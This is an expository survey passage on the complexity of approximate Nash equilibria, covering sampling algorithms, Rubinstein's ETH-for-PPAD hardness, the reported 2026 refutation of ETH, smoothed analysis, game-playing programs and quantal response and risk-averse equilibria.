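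The quasi-polynomial algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) for equilibria with a constant error ε relies on sampling. For any Nash equilibrium of a game with n actions per player, we can draw k actions at random from each player's mixed strategy and replace that strategy with an even mixture of the draws. If k is around (log n)/ε², every action's payoff against the sampled mixture is probably close to its payoff against the original strategy. So at least one pair of such mixtures is an ε-approximate equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it by trying every pair.

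Each player has at most nᵏ such mixtures, so there are at most n²ᵏ pairs to check. The running time is therefore n raised to a multiple of (log n)/ε². For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, k is about 690 if we ignore constant factors, and the number of pairs is more than 10⁴¹⁰⁰. On the same rough count, trying all 4ⁿ combinations of actions the two players might use would be faster until n reaches about 13,000, so the algorithm matters mainly for what it implies about hardness.

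It implies that the constant-accuracy problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard. If it were, a polynomial-time reduction would turn an End-of-a-Line instance of size n into a game with at most nᶜ actions, for some constant c. The sampling algorithm would then solve the instance in quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, assumes that this is impossible. His version of ETH for PPAD states that End-of-a-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the size of the description of the two circuits. Under this assumption, he proves that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium takes time

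n^((log n)^(1 − o(1))),

where n is now the number of actions. The sampling algorithm is therefore close to the best possible.

The proof uses a reduction that makes the game much larger than the original instance. An instance of size n becomes a game with about N = 2^(√n) actions per player. Since log N is then √n, an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps for the instance needs about N^(log N) for the game. The reduction has four main steps:

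1. It modifies End-of-a-Line so that moving along the path changes only a few bits at a time.
2. It turns the path into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points reveal an end. An error-correcting code spreads consecutive strings far apart, so that f moves every other point by a substantial amount in many coordinates.
3. It builds a game with about √n players, each responsible for about √n coordinates.
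4. It puts two players, Alice and Bob, in charge of these players. Alice wants her point x to match Bob's point y, and Bob wants y to match f(x).

The difficulty is that a payoff depends on one action from each player, and an action can describe only about √n of the n coordinates. Two random sets of 100 coordinates out of 10,000 share one coordinate on average, which is just enough for Alice and Bob to compare their points. But Bob must also work out parts of f(x) from the few coordinates he can see. Rubinstein makes this possible by adding to each point a proof that can be checked by reading only a small part of it.

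The sampling algorithm also remains nearly optimal at higher accuracy. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the exponent must be close to (log N)/ε² when ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Earlier methods gave a lower bound of only (log N)/ε. In the proof, one player gets a few large blocks of coordinates and the other gets many small blocks. A code limits the number of actions the large blocks require.

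Rubinstein's constant ε is unspecified, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. With payoffs between 0 and 1, these algorithms achieve an error of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that adding players makes much larger errors hard to achieve too. Under ETH for PPAD, for every error below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium with that error takes about as long as in Rubinstein's theorem.

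The new game has many players, and each chooses a sequence of t joint actions from the original game, one per round. In each round, a filter reduces the total weight of the sequences to a fixed fraction q of its previous value by penalising joint actions that do badly against the others' choices. A player earns 1 if its sequence keeps its full weight and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most qᵗ. With q = 1/2 and ten rounds, this is less than 0.001. If the choices were far from a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round, any player could earn close to 1 by choosing the best joint action each time. An approximate equilibrium rules out such a large gain, so a near-equilibrium of the original game can be recovered from the choices in at least one round.

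Foster and colleagues use Rubinstein's theorem to extend their hardness result for short lists of Markov policies to constant errors. Let n be the size of the Markov game. Their Corollary 3.4 states that if ETH for PPAD is true, then for some constant ε₀ > 0, no algorithm finds a list of n^(o(log n)) policies with error ε₀ in time n^(o(log n)). Such lists can be longer than any polynomial in n.

The o(log n) in this corollary goes slightly beyond what Rubinstein's theorem supports. According to *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023), ETH for PPAD rules out running times of n^((log n)^(1−δ)) for every constant δ > 0. An exponent of (log n)/(log log n) is o(log n), but it eventually exceeds (log n)^(1−δ) for every such δ. The corollary is safe with (log n)^(1−δ) in place of o(log n), which still covers all polynomial list lengths and running times.

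### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each contain three variables, any of which may be negated.

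In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm for k-SAT, where each clause has k variables. For any fixed k, it is

2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. A proof in the proof-checking language Lean covers a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic then released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aim for simplicity rather than speed. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a further proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which is self-contained and 18 pages long.

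The improvement over exponential time appears only for enormous formulas. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, log log n/√(log n) is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.46 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. The ratio still tends to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because its original formulation already allows for savings of this size. A short calculation shows which versions of the hypothesis are consistent with these algorithms. Suppose the two circuits of an End-of-a-Line instance have s gates in total. We can check whether a string x is a solution by running each circuit at most twice and comparing the results with x. A circuit with a few times s gates can perform this check. A 3-SAT formula with one variable for the value of each gate can express that the check succeeds, and the number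 of variables is proportional to s.

The formula is always satisfiable, so deciding whether it is satisfiable reveals nothing. But an algorithm can fix the first bit of x to 0 and test whether the formula is still satisfiable. If not, the bit must be 1. Repeating this for every bit produces a solution after at most one test per bit, and the total time is

2^(O(s·log log s/√(log s))).

This is less than 2ᶜˢ for every constant c > 0 once s is large enough, so a version of ETH for PPAD that required 2^Ω(s) steps is false.

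Rubinstein's version requires 2^Ω̃(n) steps, where the tilde means that the bound ignores powers of log n in the exponent. It therefore allows an algorithm that takes only 2^(n/(log n)^c) steps, for some constant c. The new algorithm divides the exponent by less than √(log n), so it does not contradict this version. An algorithm would contradict it only by dividing the exponent by more than every fixed power of log n. The tilde was needed even before 2026 if n counts the bits of a standard description. Naming one of m output wires takes about log m bits, so describing a circuit on m-bit strings takes at least about m·log m bits. Trying all 2ᵐ strings therefore takes only 2^(O(n/log n)) steps.

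The new algorithm also helps only if the circuits are not much larger than the strings. For strings of m bits and circuits with m² gates, the formula has on the order of m² variables, so trying all 2ᵐ strings is much faster. Fortnow notes that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Rubinstein's theorem and Corollary 3.4 therefore still rest on an unrefuted assumption. The lost logarithmic factors do not weaken them, because the o(1) in the theorem's exponent already absorbs such factors. Besides the bound for Nash equilibria, Golowich proved a lower bound for free games, in which two cooperating players answer independently chosen questions, but that bound assumed ordinary ETH, which was refuted less than two months later.

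The refutation weakens the case for ETH for PPAD. In 2016 Rubinstein gave two reasons to believe this assumption: the lower bounds for algorithms that only evaluate the circuits, and the wide use of ordinary ETH in complexity theory. The second reason no longer applies. The first is now weaker, because satisfiability would also require about 2ⁿ tests if an algorithm could only test assignments, yet an algorithm that reads the formula does better.

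The refutations do not affect the assumption that PPAD ≠ P, because the new running time is still far larger than any polynomial and none of them uses a special property of PPAD. The main hardness results for stationary equilibria and short lists therefore still hold.

### Random and perturbed games

A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on most instances, and random games are an example. Suppose two players have n actions each and every payoff is an independent random number. In any pair of actions, each player's action is the best reply to the other's with probability 1/n. There are n² pairs, so the expected number of Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises is 1, and for large n at least one exists about 63% of the time.

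Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. An algorithm that tries small sets of actions first therefore usually finishes in polynomial time. If every one-step game in a finite-horizon Markov game had such an equilibrium, backward induction could use a Nash equilibrium at each state and produce a single product Markov policy, which is a list of length one.

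However, independent random payoffs are a poor model of most real games. In a traffic or trading game, similar actions have similar payoffs, and the players' interests are related. Hard games are rare among games with independent random payoffs, but the relevant distribution of games depends on the application.

Smoothed analysis is a more demanding test, in which an adversary chooses a game and random noise then changes every payoff slightly. If games were hard only because of exact coincidences among their payoffs, the noise would make them easy. The same effect explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite its slow worst cases. For Nash equilibria, Chen and colleagues showed that noise shrinking polynomially with the size of the game does not make the problem easy, unless PPAD is in RP. If the noise is small enough, an equilibrium of the noisy game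 is still an approximate equilibrium of the original.

In 2020 Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even with noise of constant size. They needed a different argument from the one about approximation, because the sampling algorithm solves the constant-accuracy problem in quasi-polynomial time. Their construction includes a random zero-sum game that forces the players to spread their choices over many actions, and averaging over those actions largely cancels independent noise. For example, an even mixture of 10,000 actions reduces the noise by a factor of 100.

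For stationary equilibria, constant-accuracy hardness gives a similar result directly. Hansen and Nie's theorem covers every error below about 0.0006. If noise changes each reward by at most 0.0002, every policy's value changes by at most 0.0002 and the gain from any deviation by at most 0.0004. An equilibrium with error 0.0001 in the noisy game therefore has error at most 0.0005 in the original game, and finding an equilibrium that accurate is hard. If an algorithm solved most noisy versions of every game in polynomial time, PPAD would be in RP.

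Excluding degenerate games, in which payoffs are exactly tied, may not remove the computational obstacles. In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show that some learning dynamics always converge to a Nash equilibrium in games without such ties. But they conjecture that if players could compute each step of such dynamics efficiently, P would equal PPAD. For three families of dynamics, they prove that efficient computation would have similarly unlikely consequences, such as NP = RP.

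These results show that small random changes do not remove the hardness, but they leave open whether the games people care about are hard. No theorem of this kind could prove that those games are hard without a description of them.

### Programs that play poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Game-playing programs seem to be stronger evidence that worst cases do not matter. Foster and colleagues note that researchers have used no-regret methods such as Hedge to compute equilibria for successful poker and Diplomacy programs.

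Go, Stratego and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, which the hardness theorems do not cover. The polynomial-time algorithms for such games do not explain why programs play them well, because the algorithms' running time grows with the number of positions, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The programs use neural networks and search to choose good moves while visiting only a tiny fraction of the positions.

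Six-player poker and Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, are closer to the games in the theorems. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. In 2022 Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online Diplomacy league. But these results measure how well a program does against particular opponents, whereas an equilibrium requires that no player could gain by deviating. A program can win without playing an equilibrium, and nobody has shown that either of these plays an approximate one.

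An agent can win most of its games and still be easy to exploit, even in a zero-sum game. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although it did not play Go well in general. No opponent could have done this if KataGo had been playing an equilibrium strategy.

These successes therefore don't conflict with the theorems, but they show that a designer may not need an equilibrium, particularly when the opponents are people or known programs. An equilibrium's guarantee matters more when other agents can adapt to exploit the program.

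### Risk-averse and boundedly rational players

Another response is to change what counts as an equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players tend to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common version, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the action's expected payoff and τ > 0 controls how often mistakes happen.

Chicken shows why this can make computation easier. If the other driver swerves with probability q, going straight earns 3q − 2 more than swerving. A driver therefore swerves with probability

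1/(1 + exp((3q − 2)/τ)).

With τ = 1, this probability changes by at most three quarters as much as q does. So if the drivers keep adjusting to each other, they converge to a unique equilibrium, in which each swerves with probability about 0.57. With τ = 0.5, the response is steeper and the game again has three equilibria.

Players can still gain by deviating from a quantal response equilibrium. At τ = 1, a driver who always swerves earns about 0.12 more than one who follows the equilibrium. In general, a player with n actions can gain at most τ·log n. This bound also implies that the problem becomes hard again when τ is small. If an algorithm could find quantal response equilibria for every τ in time polynomial in n and 1/τ, setting τ = ε/log n would give ε-approximate Nash equilibria, and PPAD would equal P. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.01, τ would have to be about 0.0014. At τ = 1, by contrast,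 with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best action is less than three times as likely as the worst, so players largely ignore their payoffs.

Eric Mazumdar, Kishan Panaganti and Laixi Shi (2024) add risk aversion, which makes a larger class of equilibria tractable. A risk-averse player evaluates each strategy as if an adversary could shift the other players' behaviour against it, but would be penalised for doing so. If the players are sufficiently risk-averse and make enough mistakes, no-regret learning in a suitably modified game leads to an equilibrium. This works for any number of players in all normal-form and finite-horizon Markov games, and the risk aversion required does not depend on the game. The resulting equilibria match how people played in several two-player experiments.

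The result doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because an agent that cares only about its expected reward may still gain by deviating from the equilibrium. As players become less risk-averse and make fewer mistakes, their equilibria approach ordinary Nash equilibria, so the method cannot stay efficient all the way to that limit unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Whether this kind of equilibrium is acceptable depends on the agents. Risk aversion and occasional mistakes may be a more realistic model of human drivers than perfect maximisation. But if other firms can redesign their trading programs to earn more, an equilibrium that leaves such gains available may not last.
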